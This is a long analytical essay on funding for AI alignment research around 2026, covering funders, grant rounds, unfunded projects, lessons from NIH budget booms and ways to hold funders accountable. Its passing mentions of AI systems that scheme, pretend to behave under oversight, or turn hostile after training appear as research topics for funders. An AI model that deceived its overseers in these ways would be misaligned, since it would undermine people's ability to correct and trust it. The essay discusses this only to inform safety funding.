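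These companies have grown so much since then that the estimate is of little use for 2026. If they now employed 300 safety researchers at a full cost of $1 million each (both numbers are invented), they would spend $300 million a year, more than any funder in Manifund's table gives except Coefficient. The true figure could be much higher, because experiments on the largest models need expensive computing.

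Even with access to the accounts, someone would have to decide what to count as alignment research. OpenAI helped develop a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. McAleese counts this as a contribution to AI safety, and it does make models more likely to follow instructions. It also made them much easier to sell, so a company might have paid for the work without caring about alignment.

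Companies also give researchers computing time. In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, promised British safety and security researchers computing time it valued at $250 million over five years. This could greatly help laboratories that can't afford large experiments, but it doesn't cover salaries.

### Who still goes short

Even with a total of $1.85 billion in funding, applicants whom large funders don't serve can face a shortage. Individuals were the clearest case in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of their main sources of money, had made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million. Its public records show 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026. The fund's managers said this was partly because its parent organisation made it difficult to fund policy-related projects, individuals and companies.

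Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million and one full-time employee. BlueDot has done more to fill the gap. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 quick grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000. These grants help newcomers most. A researcher who has spent two years on alignment may still have trouble finding a salary for a third.

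Small projects face a similar problem when grantmakers are short of time. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range it said big funders can't serve. The round received 581 applications and funded 33. Reviewers endorsed 91, so if all the winners were among those, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost around $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expected to commit that year. This is about as direct a measurement of a funding gap as the field has, though an endorsement doesn't prove that a project was good.

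A small grant can also lead to something much larger. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how Timaeus, an alignment research group, started with $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money for more grants like it, and doesn't report how many others produced nothing.

University researchers have many potential funders but can't rely on any of them. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, closed three calls for AI safety proposals between May and August 2026 but had announced no winners by November. FLI has paused its fellowships for doctoral students, and a $10 million fund that several AI companies set up in 2023 seems to be winding down. A professor deciding whether to take on a student for four years needs funding that will last that long.

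Political advocacy is short of money for another reason. American law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from supporting candidates and severely restricts their lobbying. Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 451* (September 2026) that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered, but that some partisan organisations and especially candidates still needed small donors. More grants for alignment experiments wouldn't relieve this shortage.

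### Why the money grew and where more may come from

The recent growth in funding began before the AI incidents of summer 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient's commitments and the money Longview directed to AI safety both more than doubled in 2025, and Redwood received its $36 million grant in November 2025, eight months before the attack. Coefficient gives other reasons for expanding, mainly that powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected and that new donors may soon enter the field. The incidents may have made some funders move faster, but there is no good estimate of how much funding they added.

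Many of those new donors would be people who own shares in AI companies. Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021, is an early example. He and Tuna moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, their pledges were worth about $38 billion, but they aren't legally binding.

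Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion, as Berger told Smith. Most of it would probably go to other causes, but if 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the total in Manifund's table for 2026.

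Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell their shares, and the price may fall in the meantime. Some Anthropic employees will put their money in donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but let them choose charities years later. A research group that hires staff now because it expects these donations is taking a risk much like that of the people who left their jobs in 2022 because of FTX's money.

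## How to tell a pseudo-problem from a funding gap

People who own shares in AI companies may soon give alignment research far more money than it has had. How much that achieves depends on whether each part of the field lacks money, people or a method that nobody has invented yet, which is hard to tell from a low budget alone.

Open Philanthropy's *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research* describes an attempt to tell these cases apart. From 2015 its staff listed about 40 research areas, picked about 15 that seemed large and neglected, and had scientific advisers survey several of those, spending roughly a month on each. The surveys explained the technical obstacles well but were much less useful for judging how much money a field could use, or how much of its best work would happen anyway. The staff couldn't think of an affordable investigation that would do better.

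But the advisers did find individual grants that looked outstanding. One went to Target Malaria, which wants to use genetically modified mosquitoes against the disease. By a rough estimate, the grant would be 5 to 20 times as cost-effective as distributing bed nets, which then cost $7,500 per life saved.

Funders can therefore tell more easily whether money would help a particular proposal than whether it would help a whole field. They can do so by asking five questions, the first of which takes almost no effort to answer.

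### Can researchers name a useful first step?

Hamming wouldn't call a problem important unless somebody had a reasonable way to attack it. A funder can check this by asking researchers to write down a first step, its possible results, and what they would do after each. Yudkowsky looked for a trial of very bright lamps for winter depression, which would pass this test easily. If patients improved no more than they do with ordinary light boxes, researchers would drop the idea; otherwise, the next trial would test how much light patients need. Someone who wants to study antigravity can also propose an experiment, but would probably do the same thing next whatever the result.

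If researchers can name such a step, the question isn't a pseudo-problem, at least at this stage. If nobody can, a large programme is premature, but a cheap search for a method may still be worth funding.

The answer can mislead because researchers may name a step towards an easier question. A team that wants to know whether a very capable AI system is deceiving people may propose to count how often a current chatbot contradicts itself. The count would affect the team's next experiment, but nobody might learn anything about deception from it. So the funder also has to ask how each result would help answer the original question.

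Experts can mistake a funding gap for a pseudo-problem. In 2004, most computer scientists saw little worth trying with neural networks, while Hinton's group had plenty of ideas. A funder should ask the people who want to do the work as well as those who doubt it.

### How good are the best rejected proposals?

Reviewers can rescore the best rejected proposals and the weakest funded ones together, without knowing which is which. If the two groups get similar scores, a larger budget would pay for more work of about the same quality. If the rejected proposals score clearly lower, the extra money would mostly pay for weaker work.

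Donors rarely see what a fund has rejected. Zhang tried to help by publishing fictional versions of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, such as a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research. Donors could expect their money to pay for similar or slightly weaker projects. This was unusually candid, but the fund was asking for donations and chose which examples to show.

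Funders also turn down good proposals for reasons that more money wouldn't fix. Scott Alexander's grants programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. He explained in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he had refused many great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had a conflict of interest, or had run out of money, and only the last of these reasons is a funding gap.

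The grantmaking.ai round of 2026 provides numbers for a rough version of this test. It received 581 applications, and Manifund reports that reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, about one in five of those that remained. The round then distributed $1 million among 33 projects, an average of $30,303. If all 33 winners had an endorsement, the calculation is:

- endorsed projects that got nothing: 91 − 33 = 58
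- cost of funding them at the average grant: 58 × $30,303 = $1,757,574, or about $1.76 million

Both assumptions may be wrong. The organisers had let the people who wrote the best comments give away $100,000 of the budget, enough for about three average grants. If all three went to projects without an endorsement, 61 endorsed projects went unfunded, rather than 58, and funding them would have cost about $1.85 million. The unfunded projects may also have needed more or less than the winners. Grants could range from $5,000 to $50,000, so the 58 would have cost between $290,000 and $2.9 million.

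An endorsement doesn't prove that a project is valuable. Reviewers lost nothing by endorsing more projects than the round could fund, so they may have been more generous than they would be with their own money. They could also see one another's scores, and the earlier experiments on grant review suggest that this leads reviewers to change their own. Even reviewers who score independently can't predict results well enough to tell which of two strong proposals is better.

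Some of the 58 may also have found money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons, whose first round was 45 times as large, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Others may have gone ahead without a grant. To measure the effect of the missing $1.76 million, someone would have to follow the 58 endorsed but unsuccessful applicants and the 33 winners for several years and compare their work.

While the round was open, someone answering applicants' questions wrote that there seemed to be plenty of money but too few great applicants. Either that was wrong, or most of the 58 were good but not great.

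### Are money and good proposals both waiting?

A funder can learn a lot by comparing its bank balance with its pile of applications.

| | Good proposals waiting | Few good proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Money unspent** | Too few grantmakers, or too high a standard | No method, too few researchers or founders, or no call for proposals |
| **Money used up** | Funding gap | Spending may be about right, or researchers have stopped applying |

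The NIH institute that feared leaving $500 million unspent belongs in the top left. It had applications but too few people to process them, so another $500 million would have made no difference.

Unspent money and waiting proposals are both harder to interpret than they look. The money may already be committed to next year's instalment of a long grant. Lightcone Commons also takes applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so one project can be waiting on four lists and look like four projects. The money and the proposals are also often in different places. A rich foundation may have no open call while a small fund has a long queue, and adding up their accounts would hide both problems.

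### Do funders with different incentives all refuse?

If incentives explain why a subject lacks money, somebody with different incentives should be willing to pay for it. A company earns little from work that helps its rivals just as much, but a charity doesn't mind. A senator can embarrass a public agency but has little power over a private donor. When companies, charities, public agencies and private donors all turn a subject down, incentives become a less likely explanation and a lack of people or workable questions a more likely one.

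Counting rejections works only if the funders decide separately. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Tallinn supports the last two, and Mowshowitz has helped to choose grants for both. When all three funders reject an applicant, only a handful of people may have made those decisions.

A refusal may also have nothing to do with the research. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds acknowledged in September 2026 that it hadn't carried out some grants that evaluators had recommended. Other research may go unfunded because nobody submits a proposal, so it's worth checking that someone competent applied before counting refusals.

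### Does a trial sum attract able people and produce results?

The most expensive test is to pay for a little of the work. Before announcing the funding, the funder should write down what would count as a useful result and when to expect it. It should also ask applicants what they will do if they don't get a grant, since paying people for work they would have done anyway achieves nothing.

If a funder offers money and able people apply and learn something useful, the area probably had a funding gap. If they learn nothing, the question may be too hard for now. If hardly any able people apply, the field may lack people, or the amount may be too small to attract them.

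Failed grants are weaker evidence against a question than they seem. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a question is workable. If it is, each small grant has a 10 per cent chance of producing a useful result, and if it isn't, none will. Even with a workable question, eight grants would all fail 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), so eight failures should lower the funder's estimate only from 50 per cent to 30 per cent (0.43 ÷ 1.43). After 20 failures, it should be about 11 per cent.

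Successful trials can mislead readers because funders advertise them, as Manifund did with its early grant to Timaeus. Readers would also need to know how the other grants that year turned out.

### How fields respond to new money

Researchers don't move to a new subject just because someone offers to pay for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to persuade them. Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared each topic with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who chose to apply.

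A topic's similarity to a scientist's existing work mattered much more than money. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent, far more than NIH's common grants provide. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a small change would take an extra $1 million a year. Both figures are high, though they aren't directly comparable because he measured the change differently in the earlier draft.

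Myers also checked whether winning NIH funding changed what scientists studied. He compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Targeted grants may still be worth more than these costs, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued them were more productive. But the costs affect how we should interpret a trial. A $100,000 call will mostly attract people who already work on something similar. If nobody suitable applies, the question may still be workable but too far from anyone's current research. Students who haven't yet specialised should be cheaper to attract, though they take years to train.

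A sudden increase in funding causes other problems. Congress doubled NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* describes the increase as a surprise to biomedical scientists. Universities expanded, partly on borrowed money, and hired researchers whose salaries depended on grants. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that laboratories also took on many more postdoctoral researchers, often trained abroad, but universities didn't create permanent posts to match.

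Then the growth stopped. The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) quotes figures for the R01, NIH's standard grant for a research project:

| | 1998 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 24,240 | 29,573 in 2003 |
| Success rate | Over 30% | 20% in 2006 |
| Average grant per year | $247,000 | $388,000 in 2009 |

Applicants were therefore less likely to win a grant three years after the doubling than before it began, partly because each grant had become more expensive. About 60,000 people applied for NIH project grants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, but the number who won one in each period stayed at about 27,500, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*. The share of applicants who succeeded fell from 46 to 31 per cent. NIH's budget also lost 22 per cent of its purchasing power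 between 2003 and 2015, so the doubling was only part of the cause.

Young scientists did badly. First-time grant winners were 42.9 years old on average in 2005, up from 35.2 in 1970, according to the Wilson Quarterly (2009), which summarises a critique by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen. Most of that rise probably came before the doubling, but the extra money evidently didn't reverse it. *Doubling down* (2023) judges the overall effects "mixed, at best" and mentions the pressure to spend each year's money quickly.

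There may well have been a funding gap in 2006, when NIH's success rate was 20 per cent, since proposals just below its cut-off tend to be good. But the success rate alone doesn't prove it. Earlier funding had also helped to create any such gap by equipping thousands of people who then needed more money.

Alzheimer's research had a similar boom later. NIH's spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias rose 352 per cent after inflation, from $530 million in 2008 to $2,398 million in 2019, according to *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*. Total spending on the 46 diseases it compared rose by only 10 per cent. Bernard (2020), in *UPDATE ON NIH INCLUSION ACROSS THE LIFESPAN*, reports that the budget of NIH's institute on ageing tripled in five years, largely to fund dementia research, so much of the dementia money seems to have come after 2015.

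NIH found enough proposals to spend more than four times as much on dementia, so the field could clearly absorb money. But scientists were still far from the plan's goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025. Researchers can do competent work with a large budget and still not find a way to stop a disease. Some of the new grants may also have gone to people in neighbouring fields who described their existing research in terms of dementia, as Myers's results would lead us to expect. A funder who wants to know whether money helped has to look at what researchers learned, not how quickly they spent it.

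### Alignment research in 2023

In 2023 the answers to the five questions differed for different kinds of alignment research. Researchers could name a useful first step because they could run small experiments on existing language models, changing how they trained a model and checking whether its behaviour changed.

The Long-Term Future Fund's records show that good proposals for small projects were also going without money. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available, not because it had new doubts about the work. Bergal (2023) calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year, provided its ratings were consistent. This is good evidence of a funding gap, although many of the fund's grants weren't for alignment experiments.

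The fund's applications had also risen, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. This is weaker evidence because some of the demand was left over from a boom, as it was at NIH. FTX's money had drawn people into the field and then disappeared.

For larger projects, Open Philanthropy had money but was short of both grantmakers and excellent projects that were ready to start, which suggests there were also too few founders. More donations to Open Philanthropy would have achieved little that year, but the Long-Term Future Fund would probably have used them to pay for useful work within months.

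Comparing funders' decisions would have been almost useless in 2023 because so few funders were active. Trial grants weren't much help yet either. Timaeus received its first money that August, and it was too early to know how it would turn out.

The hardest part of alignment is keeping control of systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Specialists didn't agree on a first step, and Wentworth expected researchers to get poor feedback. An outsider could reasonably have called this a pseudo-problem for the time being and still have paid a few people to look for a method.

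### Alignment research in 2026

By late 2026 the field had much more money, and the differences between kinds of work were easier to see.

| | Small experiments on current models | New organisations | Control of systems more capable than their overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful first step** | Yes | Usually | For some parts |
| **Good rejected proposals** | Probably dozens | Few that anyone has described | No public record |
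| **Money and proposals waiting** | Both, often with different funders | Money, but few founders | Unclear |
| **Different funders willing to pay** | Yes | Mostly private donors | Governments and private donors |
| **Results from trial sums** | Some | Some | Too early to judge |
| **Most likely shortage** | Money | Founders and grantmakers | A method |

The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues is good evidence that some alignment questions are workable, because its result changed what was worth studying next. The model was not hostile when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the code, so the obvious next question was how a model picks up the apparent intention behind its training examples. If the model had stayed hostile, the researchers would have had reason to study the flaws in the code instead.

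The 58 unfunded endorsements also matter most for small projects of this kind, though the grantmaking.ai round covered AI risk in general and not all the endorsements were for alignment. Funders with very different incentives now support technical work. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has backing from governments, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and CIFAR, which once took a risk in supporting Hinton.

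Companies also pay for some of this work through a joint fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees who shared more than $5 million. One is Apollo, which is building monitors to detect scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims) by AI agents without looking inside the model. A company that sells agents can use such a monitor, so its support is easy to explain. That support is weak evidence about whether companies would pay for theoretical work with no product in view.

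New organisations mostly seem to lack people to lead them. In September 2026 Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders that lists organisations it would like to exist. It offers from $200,000 to start an organisation to more than $200 million to expand one. If many able founders respond, part of the earlier shortage came from not asking publicly. If few do, Scher's doubts about whether grantmakers can create good organisations will look stronger. Coefficient had no open jobs by mid-October, according to Manifund, so its shortage of grantmakers may have eased too, unless it was still choosing among applicants.

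Controlling more capable systems remains the hardest case. Betley and colleagues could recognise a hostile answer, but people overseeing a system that understands far more than they do might not. A system that was only pretending to behave could also give the same reassuring answers as a safe one, and an experiment with the same result in both cases can't change what researchers do next.

Researchers can get around part of this difficulty by training a current model to hide something, then asking a second team to find out what it is. The experiment has a clear result, and if the second team failed, it would go back and improve its methods. But success wouldn't guarantee that the methods work on a system that learned to hide something by itself and is better at it. The UK AISI gives a similar reason for its programme, warning that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

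Funders have already tried paying for work on one part of the problem, corrigibility, which means designing an AI system so that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2026 the Corrigibility Research Fund, managed by Max Harms, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, or about $16,500 each. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for work that people had already done. People are willing to attempt the question for modest sums, and some attempted it without a grant. This doesn't mean that anybody has a method that will work. If all eight grants led nowhere, that wouldn't mean the question is hopeless either, as the calculation with eight failures shows.

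A donor with $10 million could fund most of the endorsed small projects this month for less than $2 million. For control of more capable systems, it makes more sense to pay several groups with different ideas to look for a method, and to hold back the larger sum until one of them can describe an experiment that would show whether its idea is wrong.

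## Who holds funders to account, and what it changes

If a donor with $10 million funded neither the small experiments nor the search for a method, nobody could do much about it. People disagree about whether this freedom is a defect of private funding or the best argument for it.

### Freedom from voters and markets

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, objects in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation turns private wealth into power over public matters, and that taxpayers subsidise it through the donor's tax deduction. A shop with poor goods loses customers, and a bad politician may lose the next election, but a foundation that chooses badly can carry on for as long as its endowment lasts.

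Reich nevertheless defends foundations as a means of discovery. They can try ideas that would take too long or look too strange for a government or a company, and governments can later adopt the ones that work. Marc Kastner, then president of the Science Philanthropy Alliance, quotes Reich's view that foundations should run "long-time-horizon, risky experiments" and thinks science donors already do. One of his examples is the telescope that became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which was too risky for NSF at first. Private donors paid for the early work, and NSF and the Department of Energy joined later.

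Kastner also thinks critics exaggerate donors' power over science. In 2016 philanthropy supplied 44 per cent of the funding for basic research at American universities and non-profit institutes, but most of it came from endowments the institutions control. Donors and foundations chose the projects for only $4 billion, or 8 per cent. He adds that established foundations rely heavily on scientific advisers and peer review. This eases the worry about waste but weakens the argument from discovery, because a foundation that consults the same scientists as NSF will probably fund similar work.

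Foundations also hear little criticism from the people who could best point out their mistakes. Frederick Hess, who studies education policy, gives an example in *How Education Philanthropy Can Accidentally Promote Groupthink and Bandwagonism* (Education Next). A foundation paid for his research on school vouchers, hoping he would find that they improved whole school systems. He concluded that it was more complicated than that, and he never heard from the foundation again. Nobody had threatened him, and he accepts that the foundation could fund whomever it liked. But he thinks that even tough-minded friends soften their criticism of a funder, while hostile critics make funders defensive. A researcher with a neglected idea has a similar problem, because complaining about one refusal may hurt the next application.

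### Congress, auditors and spending categories

Public agencies answer to many more people. Congressional committees question their leaders before voting on their budgets. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, check how agencies and universities spend the money. They compare spending with the rules, which can reveal that a professor charged a holiday to a grant, but not that an agency missed a study a better programme officer would have funded.

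Legislators can expose research that funders have neglected as well as bad grants. Senator Proxmire attacked only grants that funders had made, but other members of Congress pressed NIH to study particular rare diseases after patients' groups lobbied them. Legislators are most likely to hear about neglected research when somebody has organised to tell them.

Published spending figures can help people who have no lobby. NIH sorts its grants into more than 300 diseases and research areas and publishes a yearly total for each, so anyone can compare its spending on two diseases. The totals can show that a subject may be neglected, but only once NIH has created a category for it, and a low total may just mean that NIH received few good proposals.

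### The executive order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that gave political appointees much more control over grants. Each agency must have a senior appointee review new calls for proposals and discretionary grants, which are those not awarded by a fixed formula. Appointees must use their own judgement and treat peer review as advice. Awards must advance the president's priorities where these apply. The order also directs agencies to write terms that let them end grants early, and to spread money beyond the institutions that usually win it.

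The White House justified the order mainly with examples of grants it considered foolish or dangerous, though it also complained that applicants who can pay for expert help have an advantage. One democratic argument for the order is that voters can remove a president but not a panel of scientists. The order might also help newcomers whom established scientists have kept out.

But the order makes it easier to blame someone for a bad grant, and no easier to blame anyone for a good grant that was never made. An appointee who approves an embarrassing project may have to answer for it, while one who blocks a useful call for proposals probably won't. Each extra approval also adds a point at which good work can be rejected. If three officials must agree, and each independently approves 90 per cent of good calls, 73 per cent will get through (0.9³). A fourth official would reduce that to 66 per cent.

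The order's effects are hard to isolate so far. NIH has issued far fewer calls, and Troyer saw awards stop after she had signed them, but the administration was already intervening in grants before August. In *I'm yet another victim of the Trump administration's incompetence* (2025), Robert Crease of Stony Brook University describes how NSF ended his grant in April 2025 because it did not fit the agency's priorities. The grant funded a study of relations between laboratories and their neighbours, and NSF later reinstated it.

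New grant terms can also leave work unfunded. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language, turned down $1.5 million from NSF to improve the security of Python software. Willison (2025), in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, explains that the foundation would have had to promise not to run any programme promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. The grant was large for the foundation, whose annual budget was less than $6 million. NSF had reviewed the proposal and was willing to fund it, but the work lost that funding because of the terms. These terms may not have come from the August order, however.

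### What alignment funders have disclosed

The most disputed grant in AI safety is probably the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it mainly wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

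Critics now say that the grant helped to build a company that is racing to develop dangerous systems. It also seems to have bought little lasting influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Altman returned within days. But OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations as a non-profit, so it might have survived without this $30 million, and nobody knows whether Karnofsky's presence made it more careful. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger lists early support for AI safety researchers among the organisation's biggest successes, but not the OpenAI grant.

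People argue about the $30 million grant to OpenAI because they can see what OpenAI became. The opportunity cost gets less attention, though the grant was more than three times what the rest of the field expected to spend that year. A field that small probably couldn't have used all the money at once.

Berger also acknowledges an omission in his letter, which is much less common. He says the team that funds technical AI safety had a "slow start". In early 2025 the team concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than useful approaches, and it more than tripled its giving that year. We can't tell from this which projects it missed in 2023 and 2024, or whether they would have worked.

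When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026, one of them explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that some of the most exciting grants created legal or reputational risks for the fund's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The manager admitted to "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA’s operational realities". This is direct evidence that caution led a grantmaker to pass over some grants. However, the manager thought CEA's position was reasonable and wrote that most of the fund's grants had caused no difficulty.

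The managers put about $2.8 million of the remaining money towards existing applicants and similar projects, and gave the rest to the old fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They closed the old fund instead of handing over its name because its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and they wanted donors to judge the new team on its own work. Donors can't do that yet because, according to Manifund, the new fund hadn't published any grants by 1 November. It has promised a report before the end of the year.

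The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has had the most public trouble. The company that runs its rounds can refuse to carry out a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), these organisations could only advise, but the company had first told evaluators that the organisations could approve or veto grants. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake and acknowledged that the round's process had caused delays and "backlash from some Evaluators".

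Only four of the nine advisers agreed to let the company name them. The fund's list of grants shows that three of those four (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were recommended for money in the same round. They know the field well, but they may have been commenting on competitors, and applicants can't see what any of them said.

Before the fund announced its decisions, one of the people who chose grants that year criticised it publicly in *SFF is very suboptimal*, writing that the work took much longer than the 30 hours the fund had asked for and that software sometimes deleted notes. The evaluator thought long application forms kept some promising projects from applying, and guessed that the decisions achieved more than half of what a better process could with the same budget. The company replied that its edit log showed four damaged notes, which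 it could restore, and that it had asked evaluators to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50.

Criticism like this is rare. One reader thought a private note might have been kinder. Another evaluator from the round agreed with the post but said the fund had suggested waiting until September to write about the issue that worried them most.

On 3 October the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, the researcher who had warned about government money spoiling the field. According to Manifund, its reason was that it had learned, after the announcement, of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He keeps an earlier grant that the fund had already paid. The fund recommended $258,000 for his work in 2025, but its 2026 list no longer includes him and doesn't show that its evaluators had wanted to support him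 again.

The OpenAI Foundation has disclosed much less. In June 2026 it promised to share details of its AI resilience grants soon, but it still hadn't by November. American charities must report their grants on annual tax returns, so a list should appear, perhaps in late 2027. The list won't include projects the foundation turned down, and there may be no record of them because the foundation has no application process.

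Coefficient has dealt with a different concern, that a funder might profit from its own decisions. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures will by default give any shares they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so the rule removes a significant temptation to support policies that would make the companies richer. But it doesn't change how much credit Coefficient's staff get for their choices, or give outsiders any information about the companies and charities they rejected.

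### Ways to expose a missed grant

In the worked example, the grantmaker chose the safe project because success with the neglected one brought too little reward, and because critics rarely noticed the refusal. A funder could change those incentives in several ways.

| Mechanism | How it changes the funder's reward |
|---|---|
| Publish strong rejected proposals | If another funder pays for one and it succeeds, people can see who refused it |
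| Record forecasts with each decision | A failure that the grantmaker rated as likely no longer looks careless |
| Commission independent reviews | Donors can move money to funders with better judgement |
| Offer prizes for finished work | The funder pays only for success |
| Have several independent funders | One funder can win credit for finding what another missed |
| Give grantmakers individual budgets | The person who backs a strange project gets the credit or blame |
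| Hold lotteries among near-equal proposals | Nobody has to defend choosing one over another |

After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations beyond what Tallinn had agreed to pay for, so that other donors could support them. Because the fund's evaluators liked these projects, they are better evidence of a funding gap than a list of every applicant would be. The fund could learn more by reporting which projects found another donor and what they achieved. It would need applicants' permission, since some won't want to make a refusal public or share an unpublished idea.

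Lightcone Commons shows rejected work to fewer people. Participating funders can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, as Habryka explained when he launched *Lightcone Commons*. They can also watch evaluators argue with each other. An evaluator who finds something the others missed may persuade a funder to trust them with more money, a reward few grantmakers get. The first round had no published results by November, so it's too early to judge.

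Open Philanthropy's staff have recorded predictions about their grants for years. Javier Prieto reported in *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) that 743 of about 2,850 had come due. Events happened about as often as staff had predicted. But their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.217. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so staff were only modestly good at telling which events would happen.

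Even modest forecasts can protect a grantmaker from blame when projects fail. If a grantmaker gives each of 20 projects a 10 per cent chance of success and 18 fail, the result matches the forecast. To learn about good projects it failed to fund, the funder would also have to record forecasts for the proposals it rejects. It could then check those that found money elsewhere, though they are probably better than the rest.

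Outside reviews depend on funders agreeing to take part. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had recommended the Long-Term Future Fund after evaluating it, but explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on that evaluation for the fund's successor because the team and purpose have changed. In 2026 it approached eight other evaluators but completed fewer reviews than it wanted. A bad review could cost a pooled fund next year's donations, but it would have much less effect on a foundation with one donor unless that donor agreed with it.

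With prizes, researchers bear the risk of failure instead of the funder. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of awards by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. They found that prizes attracted entrants and were associated with more patents for the same kinds of equipment, and that medals seemed to matter more than money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies check each other for security problems before deploying new systems. If a prize winner was previously refused funding, the prize can show that a funder missed a project worth supporting, but people who couldn't afford to start will never enter.

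When there are several funders, outsiders can see where they disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, and its list gives each one's share. Dovetail, an alignment research group, got a recommendation for $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz. For Oath Technologies, Tallinn's share was $2.7 million and Moskovitz's was $243,000. These differences overstate the disagreement, because a donor needs to give less when the other gives more. Still, an applicant that depended on only one of them could have ended up with much less.

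The same fund gives some grantmakers their own budgets for quick grants. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about 20 people began in 2022 with a combined $4 million, and each person's budget grows or shrinks depending on how their grants are later judged in the fund's main process. By 2026 there were around 40 people, with a combined budget of about $20 million. They approved over $8 million in April and May that year, while applicants to the main round were still waiting for decisions.

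This rewards the individual, which nothing in the worked example did. But it rewards people for predicting what the next group of evaluators will like, which may not be what turns out to be useful. It has also become a barrier. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one of these quick grants, so a project that appeals to none of the 40 will probably never reach the main evaluators. The fund has not published a comparison of these choices with those of an ordinary committee.

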